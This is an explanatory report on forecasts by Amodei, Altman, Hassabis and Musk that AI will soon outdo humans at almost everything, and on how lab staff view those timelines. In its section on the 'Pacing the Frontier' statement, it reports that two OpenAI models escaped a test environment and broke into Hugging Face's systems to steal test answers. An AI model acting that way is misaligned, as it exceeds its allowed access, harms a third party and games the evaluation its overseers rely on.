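# AI lab leaders' claims that AI agents will soon be better than humans at everything, and how to weigh them

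## What exactly is being claimed?

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Wall Street Journal he was "relatively confident" that AI models would "gradually get better than us at almost everything" in the next two or three years. That period ends between January 2027 and January 2028. The forecast appears in Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* alongside similar ones from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

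Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. A model is a program that gets its abilities from training on huge amounts of text, images and other data, rather than from rules that programmers wrote by hand. Many people know models as chatbots, which answer one question at a time. The forecasts are mostly about AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor, without a person directing each step. An agent asked to repair a website might read the code, run it, change a line, test the change and try again until the fault is gone.

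The usual name for an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, according to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Amodei dislikes the term. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, called it imprecise and laden with hype, and wrote of "powerful AI" instead, by which he meant a model with six properties:

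- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It has every channel that a person working remotely has (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet) and uses them with more skill than the most capable people in the world.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finishes them alone, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
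- It has no body, but it can operate existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or join forces as human colleagues do.

Amodei summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The list is more exact than most, but it still has gaps. For example, a task that takes "weeks" could mean weeks of a person's time or weeks of the machine's. At 100 times human speed, a machine would do nearly two years of human work in one week.

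OpenAI and Google DeepMind set other thresholds. OpenAI's 2018 charter tied AGI to paid work, whereas Google (2025) tied it to cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind researchers had already proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks a system by the percentage of skilled adults it equals or beats on most cognitive tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) builds the company's safety plans around the level called "Exceptional AGI". Legg distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

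| Threshold | Compared with | Range of work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI, Amodei | Nobel Prize winners and the most capable people alive | Most relevant fields, and anything a remote worker can do | Only through existing machines |
| AGI, OpenAI | "Humans" | "Most economically valuable work" | Unclear |
| AGI, Google | "Humans" | Most cognitive tasks | No |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | The median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | No |
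| Exceptional AGI, Shah and colleagues | The 99th percentile of skilled adults | A wide range of non-physical tasks | No |
| Minimal AGI, Legg in The Decoder | Most people | Cognitive tasks that people typically do | No |
| Full AGI, Legg in The Decoder | The whole human range, up to the makers of new scientific theories | All of human cognition | No |

Powerful AI is among the most demanding of these definitions, and a system could meet Google's while falling far short of it. Definitions also vary within a single company. Hassabis speaks of a system with *all* the cognitive capabilities of humans, while Google's own one-line definition requires only *most* tasks. Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of economic value. Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and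 that people would probably not agree on the year it arrived, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Two executives who both promise AGI by 2028 may therefore be forecasting different events.

### Four versions of the claim

Talk of AI overtaking people "at everything" runs together four claims of very different width.

The narrowest claim, that AI does all the coding at a frontier lab, has a weak and a strong version. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei distinguishes writing all the code from doing a software engineer's whole job, which also involves testing, managing cloud computers and working out what a product should do next. A lab can have AI write nearly all its code and gain rather little. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, noted in *What's up with Anthropic predicting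 AGI by early 2027?* (autumn 2025) that AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, while the staff estimated that it made them 20 to 40% faster.

A wider claim is that AI will do all AI research, including choosing which ideas to test, dividing scarce computing power among them and deciding what a puzzling result means. Greenblatt would count this as achieved if AI systems could advance AI without human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would. He estimates that making a lab's engineers effectively ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only around 70%, which suggests that much of the work lies outside engineering.

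A broader claim is that AI will do all the work people can do at a computer, including accounting, contracts, advertising, architecture and management. This is roughly what Amodei means by "powerful AI". AI companies know their own work well and have strong reasons to automate it early, but an agent that replaces an insurance underwriter needs knowledge and practice that the companies may not have readily available. Greenblatt thinks powerful AI could arrive one to four years after AI fully automates engineering, though he takes seriously the argument that the gap would be short.

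The widest claim adds all physical work, such as nursing, plumbing and cooking, which none of the definitions in the table clearly includes. Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of their requirements partly because robots lagged behind software. Amodei mentioned robots in the January 2025 interview but gave no date for them. As Windows Central quotes him, AI would become "better than almost all humans at almost everything", and would later overtake every person at every task, including robotics. His estimate of two or three years applied only to the first of these predictions.

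Each of these claims contains the narrower ones. AI researchers work at computers, so an AI that does all computer work also does all AI research, and an AI that does all AI research writes the code for it. In any future where a wider claim has come true by a certain date, the narrower claims have come true as well, and there are other futures where only the narrower ones have. Hence, for any date:

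P(everything) ≤ P(all computer work) ≤ P(all AI research) ≤ P(all coding)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster sees an 80% chance that coding will be fully automated by some date, and a 60% chance of each further step if the step before it has happened. The chance is then 48% (0.8 × 0.6) for AI research, 29% for computer work and 17% for everything. The forecaster can consistently be confident about the coding claim and still think the widest claim unlikely.

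The real dispute is over how steeply the figures fall. If automated researchers would quickly build systems that can do all other jobs, the 60% figures should be close to 100% and the four claims would come true at almost the same time. Amodei leans toward this view because he thinks AI may be one to two years from building its own successors. The ordering also depends on using the same standard for each claim, since AI might match an average office worker at every task before it can beat the best researcher at a frontier lab.

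### Better than whom, at how much, and by when

"Better than almost all humans" is a high bar for common skills such as reading or arithmetic, but a low one for specialised skills. A mediocre tax lawyer is better than almost all humans at tax law, because few people have studied it. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a system only with adults who have the skill in question, at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, and reserve their top level for systems that outperform everyone. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, use a broader comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a single well-educated adult as its standard. The choice of standard can affect when a prediction comes true, since Greenblatt thinks AI often needs more than a year to get from beating decent professionals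 at something to beating all of them.

The word "almost" also matters, because AI abilities are uneven. In early 2026, Todd found in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all people at others. An average over many tasks hides such weaknesses, so Burnell and colleagues propose profiling ten separate faculties, including memory, learning and social cognition. They expect a system with a serious weakness in even one to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to simply dividing systems into "narrow" and "general" and proposed five levels of generality for agents. For employment, the last few percent may matter more than all the rest. Amodei himself points out that when machines do 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and wages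 may even rise, but that stops being true when the machines do everything.

Being able to do a job is also different from doing it. Morris and colleagues would call a system AGI once tests show that it can perform the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it, because laws, ethics or social resistance may keep a capable system out of use. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft has a very different test, under which AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks *and* generate at least $100 billion in profit. Amodei's forecasts concern capability, and he gives a separate, slower timeline for the effects. In the January 2026 essay, he writes that AI more capable than everyone may be only one to two years away, while the disruption of half of entry-level white-collar jobs may take one to five. So neither full offices in January 2028 nor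 a wave of layoffs would be enough to show whether his capability forecast was right.

The verb in a forecast also matters, because a missed date counts for much less against a person who said "could" than against one who said "expect". In *Machines of Loving Grace* Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and added that it could also take much longer. In a March 2025 blog post about its advice to the White House, Anthropic attributed a much firmer claim to that essay: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The advice itself used "could emerge as soon as". Greenblatt, who noticed the discrepancy, reads "could" as a probability of perhaps more than 25% and "expect" as more than 50%.

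Finally, the date implied by "in two or three years" moves later whenever someone repeats the phrase. Axios remarked that such a deadline is near enough to tantalise and far enough off for people to forget it. Amodei's window, however, did not move between two of his statements, since two to three years from January 2025 and one to two years from January 2026 both mean between January 2027 and January 2028. A forecast also needs to define arrival as well as its starting point, because a lab may finish training a system and use it internally for months before releasing it. Greenblatt observes that Anthropic did not promise release in its forecast.

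### Turning the quotation into something checkable

Greenblatt rewrote Anthropic's early-2027 forecast as statements that anyone could mark false at the start of July 2027. The same treatment works for the Davos quotation, "gradually get better than us at almost everything", within "two or three years". Each loose word needs a decision. "Us" can become professionals with five years' experience, which is a stricter standard than the average person and a milder one than the best expert. "Almost everything" can become 90% of the tasks that people do for pay entirely at a computer. "Gradually" leaves open whether AI has to be ahead by the end of the period or only gaining, and the rewriting should settle on ahead, since otherwise nearly any progress would count. Three years from the interview gives the end of January 2028. The result might read:

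> By 31 January 2028, outside examiners will have tested at least one AI system, released or not, on 500 tasks drawn at random from paid work done entirely at a computer. The system will have had no more help than a new employee would get. On at least 450 of the tasks, expert judges who didn't know who did the work will have preferred the system's work to that of a professional with five years' experience.

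Amodei did not choose these terms and might object to some of them. A harsher critic would replace the professional with "the best expert" and 450 with 500, and a company considering buying such a system would want a limit on its cost. Any of these changes could reverse the verdict on the same system, so the terms have to be fixed in advance.

"Relatively confident" still needs a number, say 70%. A miss would then be unremarkable, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Forecasters commonly score such statements with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the statement came true, Amodei would score 0.09 at 70%, and a sceptic who had said 10% would score 0.81. If it did not, Amodei would score 0.49 and the sceptic 0.01.

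## What have the heads of the labs said, and how have their dates moved?

Amodei or his company made at least eight public forecasts between October 2024 and June 2026, including the one at Davos in January 2025. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who heads the lab xAI, made many more. Over this period Hassabis moved his date earlier, Amodei mostly kept his, and Altman changed the event he was predicting.

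### Amodei's window

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. He set the question aside after that one sentence and used the rest of the essay to discuss the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He also wrote that the computer clusters projected for about 2027 would be large enough to run millions of copies of a model, which is part of his definition of powerful AI.

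The reasoning behind the dates goes back to 2019 and 2020. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Amodei recalled that he and several colleagues at OpenAI recognised a pattern in those years that is now known as scaling laws. Models trained with more computation and more data, using fairly simple algorithms, get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks. Anyone who accepts this, and who knows roughly how much computing power the labs will have in three years, can expect much better models by then. But the pattern doesn't show how much computing power it takes to match a Nobel Prize winner, so predicting the year when a model will do so is still a matter of judgement.

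Amodei expressed more doubt in the Davos interview, on Tuesday 21 January 2025, than most retellings suggest. "I don't know if it'll be 2027," he said, as Windows Central quotes him. He thought it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". Slashdot, relaying a report by Ars Technica, ran a headline that put the moment when AI could overtake nearly everyone "Shortly After 2027". By September 2025, Fortune was reporting that Amodei believed AI would beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027. Amodei was partly responsible for the confusion, because he had also written in a January 2025 essay about the Chinese lab DeepSeek that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

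### What Anthropic told the White House

On 6 March 2025, six weeks after the interview, Anthropic (2025) included the forecast in its recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a national AI plan. The introduction says without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. A page later, the company anticipates that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The two forecasts are compatible, since the first sets a latest date and the second an earliest one.

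In its blog post about the submission, Anthropic merged the two statements into one stronger than either, with the earliest date now the expected one: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Greenblatt spotted the change of verb from "could" to "expect", but the period also became shorter. "Late 2026 or 2027" runs to the end of December 2027, while "late 2026 or early 2027" ends by about the spring of 2027. On Greenblatt's reading of the two verbs, the probability roughly doubled while the time allowed shrank by more than half.

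The firmer "we expect" sentence spread more widely than the submission's own wording. *What AI companies want from Trump*, a round-up of the companies' advice in the newsletter Transformer, quotes it as Anthropic's position.

The definition also changed. In the October 2024 essay, powerful AI had to be *smarter* than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while in Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the government, "matching or exceeding" one was enough. The essay also required more skill with a computer than the most capable people in the world, whereas the submission required only that a system could navigate the same interfaces as a person. The submission kept the phrase about a country of geniuses but omitted the millions of copies, their speed of 10 to 100 times a human's, and their ability to work together. A single system that equalled a laureate and worked at human speed would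 therefore meet the March definition but not the October one. Some of the added confidence may have come from this easier target, though neither document mentions a change.

### "A decent chance" and "likely"

Amodei was at Davos again in January 2026, on a panel with Hassabis. He stood by his dates and said that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. This is the strong version of the coding claim, and it had the nearest deadline of his predictions.

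*The Adolescence of Technology* followed on 26 January. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), written from an advance copy, emphasizes its warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". The essay's timeline is more measured. Amodei saw "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and "a very strong chance" in the next few. In the earlier essay, he had not attached different degrees of confidence to different dates. One reader might take these phrases to mean 40% by January 2028 and 85% by the end of 2030, while another could just as reasonably choose 25% and 75%. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he put the chance of a "country of geniuses" at about 90% within ten years and roughly even within one to three years.

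In the essay, Amodei wrote that if AI keeps improving exponentially, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI surpasses people at practically every task. He said it was uncertain whether the trend would continue, but pointed to its ten-year record. He also cited METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, which had found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about four hours. In a footnote he added that his confidence had grown over the years.

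But Amodei had warned in his opening remarks that nothing in the essay was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", and that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined. That is hard to reconcile with "a very strong chance" a few pages later. Quoting only one of these passages can make it seem that he was either sure of his forecast or only raising a possibility.

He also presented "1–2 years" as a repetition of what he had written in *Machines of Loving Grace*, but only the length of time was the same. Two years from October 2024 was October 2026, whereas the period he named in January 2026 began in January 2027. The earliest date had slipped by about a year, although the later and better-known window from the Davos interview had not changed.

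By June Amodei had made the condition central to his forecast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that if the scaling laws hold "for only a year or two longer", "we are likely to get" powerful AI. "Likely" sounds firmer than "a decent chance", but it applies only if the trend continues. To use invented figures, if the trend has an 80% chance of continuing, and powerful AI has a 70% chance of arriving if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 58%. If the trend has only a 50% chance of continuing, the overall chance falls to 40%. Amodei again cited more than a decade of evidence for trusting the trend, but gave no probability that it would continue.

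He wrote the June essay to get lawmakers to act. He argued that early policy measures were running at least a year behind the technology. Alongside the essay, Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. Whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2029 matters little to his argument, since Congress can take several years to pass a law, but it matters a great deal for judging the forecast.

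### Altman and the moving event

Altman's early predictions had later dates than Amodei's and described vaguer events. In March 2024 he expected "quite capable" systems by the end of the decade and possibly somewhat sooner, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. His best-known statement, from a January 2025 blog post, has no date. He wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI" as the company had "traditionally understood" the term. OpenAI could know how to build AGI and still need many years to build it. Time quoted the sentence alongside OpenAI's older definition, the one based on economically valuable work, which is presumably what "traditionally understood" refers to. The post's dated prediction was much more modest. Altman believed that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce.

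Within two weeks, Altman was telling OpenAI's followers to cut their expectations "100x", Fortune (2025) reported on 20 January. Some of them had taken hints from the company's employees to mean that it already had AGI.

In September 2025 Altman again pointed to the end of the decade, in an interview with the German newspaper Die Welt. Fortune quotes him as saying that he would be "very surprised" if the world did not have, by 2030, "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". A headline presented this as a prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030. He had claimed much less, because a model can do some things that people cannot without being better at everything else. OpenAI's mathematics results of 2026 arguably meet that standard already. In the same interview Altman said it was "very plausible" that in another couple of years AI would make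 scientific discoveries that humans could not make on their own, and that this would begin to feel like superintelligence, a word that usually means AI far beyond human ability.

OpenAI gave its most precise dates a month later. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, announced two internal goals: an AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki described the second as a system able to carry out larger research projects on its own. OpenAI left open how much an "intern" must do without help. Both goals concern AI research, the second-narrowest of the four claims, so OpenAI might meet both on time and still be some way from AI that can do every job at a computer. A company may also set goals with a fair expectation of missing them, and Altman said plainly that OpenAI might fail. Even so,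 these goals commit the company to more than "confident we know how" does, because they give outsiders a date and a named capability to ask about.

Meanwhile Altman was talking about AGI as a milestone that people would hardly notice. In an early version, reported by Windows Central, he imagined people saying five years later that "the AGI moment came and went". He compared it to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Computers passed it, and daily life went on much as before. In an October 2025 interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said AGI "will go whooshing by", according to Windows Central. By December he had switched to the past tense. Windows Central reports that on the Big Technology Podcast he proposed agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", regretted that "we never defined that", and suggested focusing on superintelligence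 instead.

The regret is odd, because OpenAI's charter has contained a definition of AGI since 2018. In December, Altman had spoken of AGI as already past. But some months later, in a 2026 podcast, he judged it to be very close and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to be near the threshold, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In the same conversation, he conceded that he was perhaps too confident about the models OpenAI was about to release.

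Altman's later claims are mostly about the present. In September he told Axios (2026) that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon. On 2 November, he told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was mostly not as smart as the smartest scientists at the start of the year, but "now it's mostly smarter than them". The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI had mostly been unable to do many white-collar jobs, but now it "mostly can do a lot of parts of that".

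That remark undercuts the "whooshing" proposal. If AI could not do a lot of white-collar jobs at the start of 2026, it was not outperforming humans at most economically valuable work in December 2025, so AGI by OpenAI's own definition had not yet arrived. The November claim also falls short of the charter's definition, since doing many parts of a job is different from doing the job. It is unclear what "smarter" covers. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*, took the claim as marketing and recalled the ridicule that met OpenAI's description of GPT-5 as having PhD-level intelligence, but conceded that the PhD-level claim had "sort of" come true in 2026, after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That result supports the claim for mathematics but is weak evidence about other abilities,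 such as a scientist's judgment about which experiment to spend the next two years on.

On 6 December 2026 a16z released another interview, in which Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, explains the term as a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. Altman set no date and said he could not confidently predict even what would happen in 2029. *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), 凤凰网's edited transcript in Chinese translation, gives some of his reasons. He said that staff who used OpenAI's latest internal models often misjudged what the models could do, and that hardly any expert in AI or mathematics had foreseen in January what models would be doing by the end of the year. He also had no strong sense of how much slower progress would be in fields such as biology, where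 models must wait for physical experiments. By then, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

His uncertainty is reasonable, but it leaves little that can be marked right or wrong. "The eve" could mean one year or ten, and Sanders points out that nobody has agreed on a measurable threshold for the singularity.

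### Hassabis and Musk

Hassabis was long the most cautious of the four. He had predicted that AGI would start to emerge between 2030 and 2035, and on the Davos panel in January 2026 he gave it a 50% chance by the end of the decade. He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate than the natural sciences, because a computer can quickly check a program or a proof, while a chemist has to make a compound and test it. By October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. There is no sign that he relaxed his strict definition of AGI when he changed the date.

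Musk tends to give the earliest dates. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than the smartest human in 2025 or within two years. In September 2025, Fortune reported that his date for this was 2026. He has also predicted that AI will be able to do digital work by the end of 2027. That prediction is closer to Amodei's powerful AI, because an AI could reason better than the smartest human and still fail at an ordinary week of bookkeeping.

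### How far the dates moved

The table turns phrases such as "two to three years" into calendar dates, counted from the month in which each person spoke.

| Date | Speaker | Prediction | By when | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | "Could", or "much longer" |
| January 2025 | Altman | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | No date | "Confident" |
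| January 2025 | Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | January 2027 to January 2028 | "Relatively confident"; might take longer |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission | Powerful AI, easier definition | Late 2026 or 2027; January 2029 at the latest | "Could emerge"; "will be built" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, blog post | The same | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" |
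| September 2025 | Altman | Models that do things people cannot | 2030 | "Very surprised" otherwise |
| September 2025 | Musk, in Fortune | AI smarter than the smartest human | 2026 | No probability |
| October 2025 | Altman and Pachocki | AI research intern | September 2026 | A goal |
| October 2025 | Altman and Pachocki | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A goal |
| December 2025 | Altman | AGI | Already past | A half-serious proposal |
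| January 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI | January 2027 to January 2028 | "A decent chance"; "very strong" in the next few years |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | End of the decade | 50% |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI | June 2027 to June 2028 | "Likely", if scaling laws hold |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | October 2028 to October 2029 | Expects it; no probability |
| November 2026 | Altman | AI smarter than top scientists | Already true | "Mostly" |
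| December 2026 | Altman | The singularity | No date | "On the eve" |

Amodei's forecast held steady during 2025. The middle of his window was mid-2027 in January 2025 and still mid-2027 in January 2026. By June 2026 it had moved to the end of 2027, so the predicted event was no closer than it had been five months earlier. That shift is too small to make much of, because "a year or two" is a rounded figure and five months is within the rounding. If he is still saying "a year or two" in mid-2027, rounding will no longer explain the shift.

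Hassabis, by contrast, moved his date earlier. In January 2026 he gave even odds by "the end of the decade", and nine months later the middle of his new range was April 2029. That is 20 months earlier if he meant December 2030, or eight months earlier if he meant December 2029. Either way, he moved closer to Amodei. On the December 2030 reading, the gap between their dates shrank from about three and a half years in January to about 16 months by the autumn. The January gap was probably smaller than it looks, because Amodei saw only "a decent chance" in his window, while Hassabis gave even odds.

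The same calculation can't be done for Altman. His one recurring date, the end of the decade, hasn't changed since 2024, but his prediction for it has grown from "quite capable" systems to models that do what people cannot. Over the same period, he said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, then that AGI had already been reached, and then that it was very close, before he turned to the singularity. Of all his statements, the two research goals he shares with Pachocki are the easiest to hold him to.

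## How common is this view among people who work at the labs?

No public poll appears to have asked a representative sample of lab employees when AI will surpass people at almost everything. The evidence consists of one outsider's impression of Anthropic, forecasts by a few named researchers, a small interview study, and a statement signed in 2026 by more than 1,350 employees of AI companies. Anthropic has published its staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, but employees who report a large speedup may still not expect AI to surpass people soon.

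### Amodei's colleagues

Greenblatt wrote in a footnote to his late-2025 Redwood Research post that he knew of nobody else at Anthropic with timelines as short as those of Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark. He thought many others there expected powerful AI to take "only somewhat longer". This is second-hand evidence, and Greenblatt could have known the views of only a small fraction of the company's thousands of employees.

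The timelines he had in mind ended in early 2027. Amodei's Davos window runs until January 2028, so a colleague who expected powerful AI in November 2027 would have a "somewhat longer" timeline than the company's and still agree with what Amodei said at Davos. The footnote is fair evidence that few people shared the firm forecast in Anthropic's March 2025 blog post, but much weaker evidence that few shared Amodei's looser Davos forecast.

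In May 2026, Clark (2026) published his own estimates in *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter. He put the chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help at about 60% by the end of 2028. He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. Powerful AI would also be able to do this, so Clark can't consistently give powerful AI much more than a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a month before the Davos window closes. Yet in September 2025 he had confirmed that something like the early-2027 forecast was still Anthropic's view. He may have been stating the company's position rather than his own, or he may have changed his forecast since then.

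Clark argues that AI can already do most of the engineering in AI development, and perhaps all of it. He thinks the field advances mainly by engineering, as people enlarge a system that works, see what breaks and fix it. His 2027 figure is lower because he also thinks some progress takes original ideas, and as of May he had seen few from AI. Most of OpenAI's 2026 mathematical results, which bear directly on that doubt, came after he wrote. He worked mainly from public papers and products, so outsiders can check his argument, but his figures reflect little inside knowledge. If no model can do this by the end of 2028, he says he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

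### Legg and Pachocki

Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gives a similar date for an easier milestone. In an interview with Hannah Fry, which The Decoder reported, he put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%.

Minimal AGI only has to handle the cognitive tasks that most people do, so it would not have to outdo a Nobel Prize winner at anything. Legg's full AGI is closer to Amodei's powerful AI, and Legg placed it three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Unless Legg has since shortened that gap, his forecast and Amodei's are at least about three years apart.

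At OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is part forecast and part target. When he announced it, he said the company plans around such dates internally but "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Even if OpenAI meets the goal on time, it will have automated AI research two months after the end of Amodei's window for AI to become better than humans at almost everything.

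More recently, Pachocki warned in a September 2026 blog post that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend, well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He would have little reason to write that if he expected progress to stall, but the warning doesn't make his forecast any earlier.

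### "Pacing the Frontier"

Lab employees published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026 (reprinted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wrote that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that there was "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

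Amodei, Clark and Pachocki signed the statement, as did Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division, and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. The list had 1,134 names on the first day, according to akrolsmir's copy, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives a count of more than 1,350. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing at first, but two days later Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) included it among the signatories' employers.

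Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduced, compared the first evening's signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

These shares are rough. The signatories include recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers, and at least one signatory from Google works in its cloud business. Mowshowitz also points out that far more than 4% of the best-known people at the labs signed.

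The shares don't show how many employees agree with Amodei, because people could sign without holding any particular view about dates. The sentence about automating AI research describes what the *companies* believe. An employee who sees a 10% chance of runaway progress by 2035 could sign, while one who expects powerful AI next year and opposes any slowdown would refuse. Some may also have signed because of news from a few days earlier rather than because of a forecast. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. At least one signatory cited the break-in.

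Mowshowitz took the statement as proof that many employees expect automated AI research to accelerate soon and are terrified of the result. The 70 comments that signatories left on the first day, all included in akrolsmir's copy, support him more than the statement itself does. Zhao's comment is the closest to Amodei's position. He wrote that frontier labs are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people "on almost every metric of intelligence", but gave no date. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the pretraining of Claude's base models at Anthropic, reported that the models do more of the work every month and that he was unsure "if or where it tops out".

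None of the commenters gave a numerical probability, and only one gave his own range of years for superhuman AI. Michael Tontchev, who leads a safety-testing platform at Meta, expected it within 3 to 10 years (2029 to 2036). He called that "very soon", but the whole range falls after Amodei's window. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that people inside the companies are debating whether AI will be advancing itself beyond human control "in two years or four" (about mid-2028 or mid-2030). Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said many experts consider it *plausible* that an intelligence explosion will happen within two years, meaning a runaway process in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same faster.

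### Interviews with researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four had left one. Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research, but they disagreed about how long this would take. The lab researchers were less sceptical of explosive growth than the academics were.

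That difference fits the idea that insiders lean toward short timelines, but the sample is small and far from random. The researchers invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to take part. They found some participants by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and others through recommendations and professional contacts. Lab engineers who dismiss the subject were unlikely to end up in the sample. The interviews also predate the coding agents of late 2025, which changed many programmers' minds.

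*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) is a forecasting project that surveys its members every month, including "key technical staff at frontier AI companies". Its overall figures are not an estimate of opinion inside the labs, because they also include answers from leading academics, economists and policy experts.

### Insiders who disagree

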